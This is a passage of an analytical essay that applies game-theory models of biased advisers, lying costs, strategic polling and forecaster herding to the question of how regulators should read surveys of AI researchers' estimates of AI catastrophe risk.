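This is because an adviser who wants leniency is tempted to name an interval that is too low. They hold back only if doing so would produce a rule too lenient even for them, which requires the lower interval to be wide enough to pull its midpoint well down. They are never tempted to name an interval that is too high, so the regulator can take a report of the highest one almost at face value.

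A regulator should therefore learn more when a company executive known to want light regulation calls the danger very high than when a campaigner uses the same words. Conversely, "very low" is more precise when it comes from the campaigner. But the regulator has to know which way the speaker is biased, and readers of Hubinger's post could not agree on that.

### When lying has a cost

Most people have some reason not to lie. They may dislike lying, have to falsify evidence, or risk punishment if caught. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a penalty for lying to the model. In the paper's worked example, the penalty is a constant *k* times the squared distance between the stated and the true value. If *k* is 0.25, a lie of a given size hurts the adviser a quarter as much as a rule that misses their preferred strictness by the same amount.

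Exact figures then become partly informative again. With *k* at 0.25 and a bias of 0.05, Kartik's formulas imply that an adviser who knows the danger is 0.14 reports 0.30, one who knows it is 0.32 reports 0.50, and one who knows it is 0.51 reports 0.70. The regulator can work backwards from each of these reports to the true figure. The exaggeration no longer grows without limit, because each further step hurts the adviser more than the last, and eventually the harm outweighs the benefit of a slightly stricter rule.

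The adviser fools nobody with these inflated figures and is still worse off for lying. But honesty would be even worse for them, because a regulator used to inflated figures would take an honest 0.32 to mean 0.16.

Advisers cannot exaggerate beyond the top of the scale, so everyone who knows that the danger is above about 0.80 says 1, and the regulator's best response is a strictness of 0.90. Some of this pooling remains however large the penalty for lying, although it shrinks as the penalty grows. If speakers inflate AI risk estimates in this way, we would learn least from the most extreme figures about how worried each speaker is. The ceiling in the previous section also made high answers bunch together, but there people were trying to sound moderate.

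With lying costs, the regulator's expected squared error falls from 0.016 under cheap talk to less than 0.001. Some information survives at any bias below 0.5, twice the limit without lying costs. Kartik adds that the mere possibility of a gullible reader has a similar effect, because an exaggeration might lead such a reader to react more strongly than even the adviser wants.

### What people do in the laboratory

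In experiments, people are usually more truthful and more trusting than the cheap-talk model predicts. Blume, Lai and Lim's 2017 survey, *Strategic Information Transmission*, describes the main designs. One participant, the sender, learns a number or a type and sends a message. Another, the receiver, then chooses an action, and both earn money depending on how the action fits the truth.

In the first test of the model, Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji had four senders and four receivers play twelve rounds in changing pairs. A sender could name one of four possible states or a range of them. Receivers' actions matched the truth better when the two sides' interests were closer, as the model predicts. When interests were further apart, no equilibrium could explain how people behaved.

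Cai and Wang used the states 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and let receivers choose any action from 1 to 9. They focused on a bias so large that messages should have conveyed nothing. Senders still told the truth too often, and receivers believed them too readily. Cai and Wang could sort 75% of participants by how many steps ahead they seemed to think. Very few were simply truthful or credulous. Many senders exaggerated as if the receiver would believe them, while others thought one step further and expected the receiver to discount the message. "9" was by far the most common message, which resembles the pooling at the top in Kartik's model.

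Receivers in Cai and Wang's games gained little from this extra honesty, and average earnings stayed close to the theoretical prediction. Buyers gained even less in an experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, in which sellers knew whether an asset's quality was low, medium or high. In theory the buyers should have been too suspicious to trade, whether or not sellers could make claims about quality. Letting sellers make claims led to more trades, but mainly because buyers believed over-optimistic ones, and as a result they often paid more than the assets were worth.

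It is not clear that experience cures this. Blume and colleagues report that in the last five of 40 rounds of an earlier experiment by Blume and others, some senders were still getting a result that no equilibrium allows. But in Battaglini and Makarov's games, behaviour moved closer to the predictions as people learned. Wang, Spezio and Camerer tracked senders' eyes and found that their pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which might indicate guilt or just mental effort. If it is guilt, senders bear a lying cost of the kind Kartik assumes, even when the message itself is free.

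In Wood's experiment, the state was a number from 1 to 5, and some senders could use three vaguer messages, such as "the state is 1, 2, or 3", as well as the exact ones. Receivers learned more when the vaguer messages were available. A pollster could copy this by letting AI researchers answer with ranges. A researcher who would shade an exact percentage might be more willing to give an honest range, though a game about the numbers 1 to 5 is only weak evidence of that.

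### Warnings to people who harm each other

So far the adviser has wanted a higher or lower figure. Colo and Pommey (2026), in *Communication Failure*, show that an expert who wants only what is best for everyone can face the same problem. Their main example is climate change. Each of *n* people or countries chooses how much to do of something that benefits them but harms everyone, such as burning fuel. Only the expert knows how severe the harm is.

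Each person weighs their own benefit against the harm to themselves, while the expert weighs that benefit against the harm to all *n* people. The expert would therefore like each person to act as though their own share of the harm were *n* times as large as it is. Because the listeners know this, they expect the expert to call the harm severe whether or not it is, so they ignore the warning.

Suppose people think that the harm to each of them is somewhere between 1 and 10, with an average of 5.5, and that there are six of them. Even if the harm is as mild as it can be, the expert would like everyone to act as though it were 6. That is more than the 5.5 they already expect, so the expert wants to alarm them whatever the truth is. Under two fairly mild technical assumptions, Colo and Pommey prove that warnings convey nothing whenever

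average expected harm to one person ≤ *n* × lowest possible harm to one person

This is more likely with more people, lower expected harm to each of them, and less uncertainty about how bad the harm could be. The table applies the condition to invented numbers.

| Range of possible harm | Average expected harm | Warnings certainly fail from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6 people |
| 1 to 10, mild harm more likely | 3 | 3 people |
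| 1 to 3 | 2 | 2 people |
| 1 to 100 | 50.5 | 51 people |

With fewer people than this, warnings may or may not work. Uncertainty about the harm can make warnings easier to believe, which is perhaps surprising, since experts often worry that admitting uncertainty will weaken their message. If the harm could turn out to be very mild, people may already be more careful than the expert would think necessary in that case. The expert would then have a reason to reassure them, and people can more easily believe a warning from an expert who sometimes wants to reassure them.

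Colo and Pommey think that real experts mostly tell the truth and that their audiences discount what they say anyway. As evidence, they cite experiments by Lupia in which people's trust in a speaker depended on whether they thought the speaker was knowledgeable and shared their interests, while party and ideology had no additional effect. This fits the model, but also many simpler accounts of trust. A more distinctive prediction is that trust should fall as the number of people contributing to a problem rises. Colo and Pommey suggest testing this by comparing global climate policy with local pollution, but they don't report such a comparison.

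They also acknowledge that the model leaves out experts' reputations, which might restore some credibility, and assumes nobody can check what the expert says. They think it best fits the late 1980s and early 1990s, when scientists were warning about warming that the public could not yet see. They expect warnings to work better when experts address a small group of political decision-makers instead of the general public.

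Even a warning system that people believe can leave them worse off. In one of Colo and Pommey's numerical examples, with four people, the expert can credibly tell them whether the harm is mild or severe, but this doesn't improve average welfare. This is probably because people who learn that the harm is mild do more of what hurts the others, so the expert has to choose between informing people and protecting them.

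### Climate scientists seem to have understated

If listeners discount climate warnings because they expect exaggeration, they may be correcting in the wrong direction. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argues that climate scientists tend towards caution, which it calls "erring on the side of least drama". According to the paper, scientists had under-predicted at least some important features of global warming, particularly in the physical-science reports of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel. Pieuvre.ca, a French-language site, mentions two similar earlier findings. In 2008 the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr found that sea levels had risen faster than two of three previous IPCC reports projected. A 2009 review of hundreds of climate studies found several subjects on which scientists had underestimated what would happen and none on which they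 had overestimated it.

The low forecasts may have been sincere. One possible cause, Brysse and colleagues suggest, is that scientists value restraint and moderation and so hesitate to make dramatic predictions. Such norms could affect what scientists conclude as well as what they are willing to publish, but only the effect on publishing would count as shading.

This evidence is compatible with Colo and Pommey's argument, which concerns what audiences expect of experts. It suggests that understatement by scientists and discounting by readers can add up. If scientists believe a harm is 10 but report 7, and readers who expect exaggeration take this to mean 4, the readers end up further from the scientists' real view than if they had believed the report.

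### Developers in a race

Colo and Pommey apply their model to climate change, vaccination and central banks. Extending it to companies racing to build more powerful AI is an inference, and only part of the model carries over. Each company gains from moving quickly, and all of them share the risk of a catastrophe. An expert who cares about everyone would want each company to be more careful than it would choose to be on its own. A company that knows this might discount the expert's estimate as a tactic to slow it down, even if the expert is candid.

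Under the model's conditions, warnings about AI should be more likely to succeed than warnings about the climate, because there are few leading developers, a catastrophe would kill their staff along with everyone else, and the size of the risk is very uncertain. If developers expect a risk of 10% on average and think it could be as low as 0.1%, warnings are guaranteed to fail only if there are at least 100 developers. If they expect the same average but are sure that the risk is at least 2%, five developers are enough to guarantee failure.

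But these numbers leave out everyone who is not in the race, because in Colo and Pommey's model the people who cause the harm are the same people who suffer it. An expert on AI risk would also count billions of bystanders, which makes the gap between the expert's aims and a developer's much wider than the number of companies suggests. The size of the gap depends on how much developers care about other people's lives.

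A race also gives companies a different reason to ignore a warning. In the climate model, a country that expects others to pollute more has a reason to pollute less, because each additional unit of pollution does more damage. But an AI company that expects its rivals to speed up may well speed up too, even if it completely believes an expert's estimate. Its failure to slow down therefore doesn't show that the warning lacked credibility.

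Finally, the expert in the model knows exactly how bad the harm is, and nobody else can check. AI developers employ their own researchers and can test their systems, so they don't depend entirely on an outsider's word. Colo and Pommey also assume a single expert, or several who coordinate well enough to speak as one, but AI researchers disagree with each other in public.

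## Polling many advisers who want to influence policy

A regulator who distrusts one biased adviser might poll a thousand instead. In the invented survey, adding respondents reduced every error except the bias they all shared. But when respondents want to influence policy, a bigger sample can also make each of them less truthful, because they take account of how many others are answering.

### Why honesty is easier in a small poll

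Morgan and Stocken (2008), in *Information Aggregation in Polls*, analysed a policymaker who polls constituents before choosing a policy. The constituents differ in what they know and in their ideology, meaning how far they want policy to depart from what the facts alone would justify. Morgan and Stocken found that everyone telling the truth is an equilibrium if the poll is small, but not if it is large.

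A lie in a small poll can move policy too far. In a simplified model with invented numbers, each of *n* researchers has seen one piece of evidence about AI, either worrying or reassuring. The danger is the chance, from 0 to 1, that any one piece of evidence is worrying. The regulator initially considers every level of danger equally likely. It then counts the worrying answers, *k*, and sets the strictness of a rule equal to its best estimate of the danger, (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

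One more worrying answer therefore makes the rule stricter by 1/(*n* + 2). Consider a researcher who has seen reassuring evidence but wants the rule to be 0.05 stricter than the danger warrants. In a poll of four, a lie adds 0.167, so the researcher can expect a rule 0.117 too strict for their taste instead of one 0.05 too lenient. They are better off telling the truth. In a poll of 100, a lie adds only 0.01, which is a small step in the direction they want. Honesty survives only if the step is at least twice the largest bias, *b*, among the respondents:

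1/(*n* + 2) ≥ 2*b*

| Largest bias | Largest poll in which everyone is honest |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 48 |
| 0.001 | 498 |

Ishida and Shimizu (2012), in *Can More Information Facilitate Communication?*, describe how anything else the receiver knows, including other people's answers, generally weakens the strong reaction that deters an adviser from exaggerating. They found an exception when the receiver's own evidence is either exactly right or worthless, and the receiver cannot tell which. An honest report tends to agree with this evidence, so the receiver gives the evidence more weight. A false report tends to conflict with it, so the receiver discards the evidence and relies entirely on the report, possibly going further than the adviser wanted. A regulator that tests AI systems itself might therefore get more honest answers than one that knows nothing, at least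 if its tests are sometimes useless.

Large polls can still be informative in Morgan and Stocken's model. In one equilibrium, the constituents sort themselves into centrists, who answer truthfully, and extremists, who do not. A policymaker who accounts for this can learn everything the constituents know as the poll grows.

A pollster who doesn't allow for strategic answers gets both the estimate and the margin of error wrong. Imagine that 60% of 1,000 researchers answer truthfully, 30% always say "worrying", and 10% always say "reassuring". If 54% of the answers are "worrying", the usual calculation gives 54%, plus or minus 3 points. But 30 of those 54 points come from the people who always say "worrying". The other 24 come from the truthful researchers, so 24 out of 60, or 40%, of the truthful answers are "worrying". The margin of error on this corrected figure is about 5 points, because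 only the truthful answers carry information. Morgan and Stocken construct estimators that account for strategic answers. The crude correction in this example requires knowing how many people fall into each group, which would be hard to find out for AI researchers.

### Exaggeration grows with the number of respondents

Respondents can also have reason to exaggerate when the group as a whole has no bias in either direction. In *Communication for Public Goods* (Kawamura, 2008), each person has an ideal policy between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a decision maker wants to choose the average of these ideals. This could describe AI researchers who each think policy should follow their own credence. A single respondent would have no reason to lie, because the decision maker would adopt their ideal.

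In a group of six, however, each answer counts for only a sixth of the result. Someone whose ideal policy is 0.6, and who expects the other five answers to average 0.5, can expect a policy of about 0.52 if everyone is honest. To raise it to 0.6, they would have to answer 1.1, which is off the scale. The decision maker knows that respondents have this incentive to exaggerate and discounts high and low answers, but respondents still exaggerate.

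As with a single biased adviser, the decision maker learns only which interval contains each person's ideal. Kawamura applies the result to questionnaires with five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". His formulas give these figures.

| Respondents | Lowest ideal for which people say "strongly agree" | Share choosing one of the two "strongly" options |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.585 | 83% |
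| 6 | 0.523 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.501 | 99.7% |

With six respondents, those who answer "strongly agree" have ideals that average 0.76, so a reader who takes that answer to mean close to 1 will overestimate how strongly they feel.

Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem because nobody can exaggerate a "yes". However many people answer, there is an equilibrium in which those whose ideal policy is above 0.5 say yes and the rest say no. In a large group, this conveys almost as much as the best equilibrium with more options, since nearly everyone would choose an extreme even if they had those options. Yes-or-no questions don't remove a bias towards stricter or looser policy, though. If one of six respondents is known to want the policy 0.42 higher than their information justifies, they say yes whenever that information points to anything above 0.042, so their "yes" conveys very little information.

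Whether researchers answer honestly also depends on the threshold in the question. In Kawamura's model the threshold is the expected average, so people on either side of it want to push policy in opposite directions, and they can do so by answering truthfully. A regulator can't count on the same honesty at whatever threshold matters for its decision. If it asks whether the risk of AI catastrophe is above 5%, and researchers expect policy to end up reflecting a risk of about 15%, a researcher who believes the risk is 8% will want to pull policy down, and can do so only by falsely answering "no".

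*Eliciting information from a large population* (Kawamura, 2013) considers a decision maker who doesn't know how opinions are distributed. Even an unlimited sample would not reveal the distribution, because the incentive to exaggerate grows with the sample size. The decision maker may do better with fewer respondents who answer more informatively, particularly if the decision maker knew little to begin with. A short guide to this research, *Kohei Kawamura on designing and interpreting customer reviews*, suggests that readers of large surveys may want to ignore how strongly people agree and count only how many do.

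### Steering a published average

Kawamura's decision maker discounts extreme answers, but pollsters usually publish a statistic. Suppose three people want the published mean to be 10, 20 and 60 respectively, and each can give any answer from 0 to 100. Honest answers would produce a mean of 30. The first two want it lower and the third wants it higher, so they report 0, 0 and 100, and the mean is 33.3. Nobody can bring the mean closer to their preferred value by changing their answer, since the first two can't go below 0 and the third can't go above 100.

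The mean hardly moved in this case, but it no longer reflects how much anyone wanted. If the three had wanted 1, 2 and 40, they would still have reported 0, 0 and 100, giving a mean of 33.3 instead of the honest 14.3.

*Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2015) studies this kind of contest, with LIBOR and online reviews among its examples. In the model, each participant knows one part of the truth and wants the average answer to be higher or lower than the truth by a known amount. To raise the average by 5 points, a participant must add 15 points to their own answer in a group of three, and 500 in a group of 100. They must also add enough to cancel what people on the other side subtract, and those people respond in turn. Only the limits of the scale stop this escalation. In equilibrium, all participants except at most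 one reach a limit at least some of the time, and when they do, their answers bunch at that end of the scale.

Who gets the average they want can depend on where the limits on answers are set. If answers in the three-person example could go up to 200, the third person would report 180 and get the 60 they wanted. Rausser and colleagues similarly find that when only the lower limit binds, the participant who most wants a high average does best. Surveys about small risks are similarly lopsided. If nine researchers want a published mean of 2% and one wants 10%, the nine can lower their answers by only two points each, while the tenth can raise theirs by 90. The nine report 0%, the tenth reports 100%, and the published mean is 10%.

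In an experiment reported in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders who privately knew their own preferences sent simultaneous messages to a receiver. The senders consistently exaggerated, but by less than would have served them best, so they conveyed more than the theory predicted. Their exaggeration increased over time until communication broke down. Models in which people think a few steps ahead, or learn what to expect from others, explained only part of this behavior. Minozzi and Woon later suggested, in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (2024), that experiments may artificially encourage exaggeration by restricting what people can say. Most surveys about AI risk also ask for a number, but a researcher usually answers a given survey only once, so has less chance to learn from other people's exaggeration.

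Publishing the median removes the incentive to steer in the three-person example. Honest answers of 10, 20 and 60 give a median of 20. The person who wants 10 can't lower it, because their answer is already below the median, and an answer above 20 would only push it up. Similarly, the person who wants 60 can't raise it, and the person who wants 20 already has what they want. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin proved a general version of this result. If people always prefer a result closer to their ideal, then every rule that treats everyone alike, uses only the stated ideals and never rewards lying takes the median of the answers, possibly along with some numbers fixed in advance.

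The median can still be biased if everyone shades their answer in the same direction. Moulin's result implies that people have no reason to misreport the figure they want published, but that figure may differ from what they believe. Suppose the three people have credences of 20%, 30% and 70%, and each thinks the public would react best to a figure ten points below their own credence. They want the median to be 10%, 20% and 60% respectively, so they have no reason to report anything else, and the published median is 20% instead of 30%.

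### Answers that matter only when they are decisive

When a regulator must choose between adopting a rule and doing nothing, an individual answer matters only if it changes the decision. Chen (2025), in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, shows that this can undermine honesty even among respondents who all want the same thing. In his model, each sender receives a weak private signal about the state of the world and approves or rejects a proposal. The receiver sees how many approved and then does whatever seems best.

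Chen starts from earlier work that assumes everyone would agree if they knew the facts. In the table below, the proposal is a safety rule, the senders are AI researchers and the receiver is a regulator. Everyone's payoff is 0 if there is no rule.

| Payoff from the rule | High danger | Low danger |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1 | −1 |
| Regulator | *t* (more than 1) | −1 |

Researchers want the rule if the chance of high danger is above one half. The regulator wants it at a lower chance, above one third when *t* = 2. A large enough poll can still reveal whether the danger is high, as long as *t* isn't too big. Chen then adds a medium level of danger, at which researchers and the regulator would disagree about the rule even if they both knew the danger level.

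| Payoff from the rule | High danger | Medium danger | Low danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Regulator | *t* (more than 1) | 1 | −1 |

An example with 20 researchers and invented numbers shows what goes wrong. Each researcher has a 70% chance of seeing worrying evidence if the danger is high, 50% if it is medium and 30% if it is low. Beforehand, everyone thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is high, 25% that it is medium and 25% that it is low, and *t* is 2. If every researcher approved the rule whenever their evidence was worrying, the regulator would adopt it after eight or more approvals. Exactly eight approvals are slightly more likely if the danger is medium, when the average is ten, than if it is low, when the average is six.

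A researcher with worrying evidence would, on that evidence alone, put the chance of high danger at 64% and want the rule. But their answer changes the decision only if exactly seven of the other 19 approve, and about 13 should have approved if the danger were high. When their answer matters, the chance of high danger is therefore only about 3%, and the researcher would rather not have the rule. Anyone with the same evidence does better by rejecting it, so honesty is not an equilibrium.

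Larger polls make this worse. With 1,000 honest researchers, the regulator would need about 400 approvals to act, but about 700 would approve if the danger were high. A researcher whose answer decided the outcome could therefore practically rule out high danger.

Researchers can stay even partly honest only if approvals are so rare that a researcher whose answer decides the outcome still can't rule out high danger. Chen proves that people with reassuring signals always reject, and that people with worrying signals approve with a probability that shrinks towards zero as the poll grows. The expected number of approvals stays below a fixed limit however many people are asked, so each message carries almost no information and the total information is limited too.

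The regulator therefore never fully learns the state. In any equilibrium where the poll is informative, researchers who saw the final count would make the same decision as the regulator. They would disagree with the regulator if a count revealed medium danger, so no count can reveal it. The regulator also sometimes makes the wrong choice when the danger is high or low, even though everyone would agree on the right one.

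Even a tiny chance of medium danger can make a large poll uninformative. With the same signal probabilities and no possibility of medium danger, a large poll can reveal the truth whenever *t* is below about 5.4. If medium danger has any chance, a sufficiently large poll conveys nothing when *t* is above about 2.3. Below that, it conveys some information if medium danger is unlikely enough. Offering more answers doesn't help much. Assuming that people with more worrying evidence give more worrying answers, respondents in a very large poll give the lowest answer unless they have the most worrying evidence possible, and even those who have it usually give the lowest answer.

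Chen assumes that the senders all have the same preferences, that everyone knows what those preferences are, and that the senders all follow the same strategy. If they could follow different strategies, Chen expects that the best outcome would have a limited number answering truthfully while the rest ignored their signals. The argument also works if the researchers want a rule at medium danger and the regulator does not, because the "proposal" could be to do nothing.

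Chen's reasoning also assumes that senders care only about the decision, which is hard to believe of a very large survey. In the example with 20 honest researchers, each has about a 6% chance of being decisive. With 1,000, the chance is less than one in ten billion, so even a very slight dislike of lying would outweigh the expected gain. The reasoning therefore seems more plausible for a committee of 20 experts than for a survey of thousands.

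### Committing to a decision rule

The regulator in Chen's model could do better by promising in advance how to respond to the answers. If medium danger were impossible, a promise to adopt the rule whenever more than half of respondents approve would make a large poll reliable. When medium danger is possible, any fixed approval threshold produces the outcome the researchers want, which is no rule at medium danger.

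Chen's solution is to choose at random between two cut-offs without telling respondents which applies. With the numbers above, the regulator would almost always require about 40% approval and very occasionally about 70%. A researcher whose response is decisive near 70% can infer that the danger is high and wants to approve, which offsets the reason to reject near 40%. The higher cut-off needs only a tiny probability because counts close to 70% are common when the danger is high, while a count of almost exactly 40% is rare at any level of danger. This would work in theory, but a regulator would struggle to justify ignoring a 60% majority because a lottery had selected the higher cut-off.

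In Chen's model, all the signals concern the same state, so answers tend to agree. *Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2026) examines what a receiver can do when each person holds a separate piece of information and the reports can't be checked against each other. In its example, each of two senders has a signal of −1, 0 or 1, all equally likely. If the receiver accepts a proposal, the receiver gains the sum of the signals and the senders gain that sum plus 3. The senders therefore always want acceptance, and a single sender who knew both signals could convey nothing.

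With the information divided, the receiver can use the following rule:

| Sum of reported signals | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| −2 or −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | 1/3 |

A sender with a signal of −1 who claims 0 guarantees acceptance if the other sender reports 0. But if the other reports 1, the lie raises the total from 0 to 1 and cuts the chance of acceptance from 1 to 1/3. The gain and the loss cancel, so the sender has no reason to lie. The receiver's expected payoff is 4/27, a third of what they would get if they knew both signals.

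Best and colleagues find that the optimal rule for a very large group accepts a proposal when the reported total is moderately high and rejects it when the total is low or extremely high. Extremely high totals are rare if people are honest and relatively more common if someone exaggerates, so rejecting them discourages lying with the least loss to the receiver. The receiver still falls short of the ideal outcome, because some of the rejected proposals are the best ones.

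A regulator following this advice would refuse to impose a safety rule when researchers were almost unanimously alarmed. That policy would be hard to defend if the alarm might be sincere and the danger were extinction. The model also fits AI risk imperfectly, because researchers read much of the same evidence and a regulator can compare what they say about it.

### Do respondents to AI surveys behave like this?

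None of these models was built for surveys of AI researchers, and how well they apply depends partly on whether respondents think their answers influence policy. In an anonymous survey that publishes the median of thousands of answers, one answer has almost no effect, and no regulator has promised to act on the result. In theory, people exaggerate more when they have little influence, but they may instead stop trying to influence anything and say what they think. It is easier to imagine respondents trying to influence policy in a survey like the one with 44 respondents from the opening section, where they may have known who would read the results. By the formula for small polls, a bias of just over 0.01 would be enough to make someone lie in a poll of that size.

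Chen's result also requires respondents to share a goal. The staff of one organisation might, but AI researchers as a whole disagree about how strictly to regulate the technology. The tug-of-war that Rausser and colleagues describe fits such a group better. If its members were trying to steer a mean, many answers would be at 0% and 100%, rather than clustered at moderate figures as they would be if people were trying to sound reasonable.

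Signing a joint statement about AI risk is also a yes-or-no answer, and people may sign in the hope of influencing policy. So if the signatories all want the same policy, a government may learn little more about the danger from a thousand signatures than from twenty.

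## Forecasters who want to look well informed: evidence from economics and finance

The respondents in the polling models misreported because they wanted to move policy. Economists who forecast growth or company profits often don't mind what their clients do with the numbers, but wanting clients to think they are good at forecasting can be enough to make them misreport. Researchers can check how much they misreport because growth and profits eventually become known.

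### When agreement looks like skill

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, explained why a manager might ignore their own information and copy another manager's investment. They assumed that skilled managers tend to see the same thing, because each observes part of the same truth, while unskilled managers see unrelated noise. Two managers who agree are then more likely to be skilled than two who disagree, so the one who decides second can look more skilled by copying the first.

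This example uses invented numbers and the simple version of the model in Moreno de Barreda's *Reputational Herding* (2011). Two analysts say in turn whether a company's profits will rise or fall, and the two outcomes are equally likely beforehand. Each analyst has a 50% chance of being skilled and doesn't know whether they are. A skilled analyst's evidence is right 80% of the time, and an unskilled analyst's is right 50% of the time. If both are skilled, they see the same evidence.

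Suppose the first analyst honestly says "fall", but the second has evidence of a rise. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so the second analyst thinks a rise and a fall are equally likely. If clients expect both analysts to be honest, they will use the company's results to work out the chance that the second one is skilled.

| Second analyst | If right | If wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
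| Agrees with the first | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Disagrees | 53% | 13% | 33% |

The second analyst's reputation suffers very little if both forecasts are wrong, because the same misleading evidence could have fooled two skilled analysts. It also hardly improves if only the second forecast is right, because two skilled analysts would have agreed. The second analyst therefore says "fall" too. Clients who understand this learn nothing from the second forecast, so they still give the analyst a 50% chance of being skilled, which is better than the 33% the analyst could expect from disagreeing.

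Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that herding doesn't require skilled people to see the same evidence. If the skilled analysts' evidence were independent, the second analyst in the example would expect the same reputation, 45%, from either answer. This tie depends on a rise and a fall being equally likely at the start. Suppose instead that everyone initially gives a rise a 60% chance and the first analyst says "rise". A second analyst with evidence of a fall puts the chance of a rise back at 60%, and can expect a reputation of 48% from agreeing and 42% from disagreeing. Whatever the initial odds, someone in a long enough line of such analysts will start to copy.

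### Shading towards the consensus

Forecasters who publish at the same time can't copy each other, but they can lean towards what everybody already knows. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, modelled this with normal distributions. Before anyone makes a forecast, the public consensus is that growth will be *μ*, with precision *ν* (one divided by the variance). Each forecaster also has private evidence, *s*, which equals actual growth plus a random error and has precision *τ*. The honest forecast is a weighted average of the two:

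*h* = *ws* + (1 − *w*)*μ*, where *w* = *τ*/(*τ* + *ν*)

Clients know the consensus, so if they expect honesty they can work back from *h* to *s*. Later they compare *s* with actual growth, since skilled forecasters have more accurate evidence. But the forecaster expects growth to be *h*, not *s*, and would therefore like clients to think that the private evidence was *h*. The forecast that makes them think so is

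*wh* + (1 − *w*)*μ* = *w*²*s* + (1 − *w*²)*μ*

Suppose the consensus is 2%, the private evidence points to 4%, and both are equally precise, so *w* is ½. The honest forecast is 3%. Clients who hear 3% infer that the evidence pointed to 4%, which is one percentage point above what the forecaster expects to happen. If the forecaster says 2.5%, clients infer that the evidence pointed to 3%, which is what the forecaster expects.

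Clients who anticipate this will infer from a forecast of 2.5% that the evidence pointed to 4%, so the forecaster has to shade further. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, no equilibrium allows clients to recover the exact evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe an equilibrium in which forecasters reveal only whether their evidence is above or below the consensus. If the consensus and the evidence each have a standard deviation of one percentage point, clients take "above" to mean growth of about 2.6% and "below" to mean about 1.4%. These forecasts are correct on average but coarse, because a forecaster whose evidence points to 2.1% gives the same answer as one whose evidence points to 5%. The expected squared error is 0.68, compared with 0.5 for an honest forecast and 1 for the consensus alone.

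In *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), the same economists proved that experts who want to look well informed will not be fully honest, under almost any assumption about how continuous evidence relates to skill. In their main examples, experts lean towards what people already expect because an extreme prediction looks like the product of noise. But experts who know how good they are may exaggerate to look as if they have excellent evidence, since better evidence tends to move people further from the consensus.

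### Contests reward standing out

Competition can also push forecasts away from the consensus. The Wall Street Journal has ranked economic forecasters twice a year and written about the winner. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2004 model of such a contest, very many forecasters enter, and the most accurate share a prize.

A forecaster is most likely to be right by giving the honest figure, but many rivals will also be right if growth turns out close to the consensus. Moving slightly further from the consensus barely reduces the chance of being right, because that chance is almost flat around its peak, and it noticeably reduces the number of people who would share the prize. If everyone else were honest, the forecaster in the example would do best to say 4% and ignore the consensus altogether. When everyone reasons this way, the rivals are more spread out and the temptation is weaker. In equilibrium,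 the weight on private evidence is

(√(*τ*² + 4*ντ*) − *τ*) / 2*ν*

With equal precision this is 0.62, which gives a forecast of 3.2%.

Exaggeration makes each forecast less accurate, but it can improve an average. Honest forecasters all give some weight to the same consensus, so their average gives it too much weight. Suppose nine forecasters have independent evidence that averages 4%. The best estimate using all their evidence is 3.8%, but their honest forecasts average 3%. The table shows the expected squared errors for a reader who takes the published figures at face value, if the nine weight their own evidence as in the models above.

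| Forecasters' behaviour | Weight on own evidence | Error of one forecast | Error of the average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shading for clients who expect honesty | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Honest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Exaggerating as in a contest | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.19 |

Marinovic and colleagues model forecasters who want both to look skilled and to beat other forecasters. These forecasters are honest only if the two motives happen to cancel out exactly. When the wish to look skilled is strong enough, they give coarse forecasts instead of exact ones, so judging forecasters only against each other might produce more informative forecasts than judging each one's skill.

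### What herding does to a survey

Suppose AI researchers' credences average 20%, but the public consensus is 5%. Each researcher reports a weighted average, with a weight of 0.6 on the consensus and 0.4 on their own credence.

| | Five researchers (%) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credences | 5, 10, 20, 25, 40 | 20 | 12.2 |
| Published estimates | 5, 7, 11, 13, 19 | 11 | 4.9 |

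The published mean is 11%, and the spread is 40% of its true size, which also makes the survey look more precise. With 100 researchers and the same spread of credences, an honest survey would give a mean of 20%, plus or minus 2.4 points, while the herding survey gives 11%, plus or minus 1 point.

A reader who knows the consensus and the weight researchers put on it can undo this by subtracting 3 percentage points from the published mean and dividing by 0.4, which gives 20% again. This works for the mean even if some researchers lean on the consensus more than others, as long as how much they lean on it is unrelated to their credences. But the result is sensitive to mistakes about the weight and the consensus. If the reader thinks the weight is 0.5, the corrected mean is 17%, and if they think it is 0.7, it is 25%. A reader who gets the weight right but thinks the researchers had a consensus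 of 8% in mind gets 15.5%.

When people speak in sequence, the correction can fail completely. The second analyst in Scharfstein and Stein's model says "fall" whatever their evidence shows, so a reader can't recover that evidence from the answer. Suppose 100 forecasters each have independent evidence that points the right way 65% of the time. If everyone after the first copies the first answer, their unanimous verdict is right 65% of the time, whereas a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time if they all answered honestly. If later speakers only lean towards earlier answers, a reader could in principle work out each speaker's evidence, but only by knowing what that person had heard before speaking. That would be very hard to establish for estimates of AI risk that people have stated over several years in interviews, posts and surveys.

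Researchers who sincerely defer to the consensus can produce the same 11%. In the normal model, an honest forecaster gives the consensus a weight of 0.6 if it is 1.5 times as precise as their own evidence. Adjusting such a survey to 20% would attribute to the researchers a view they no longer hold.

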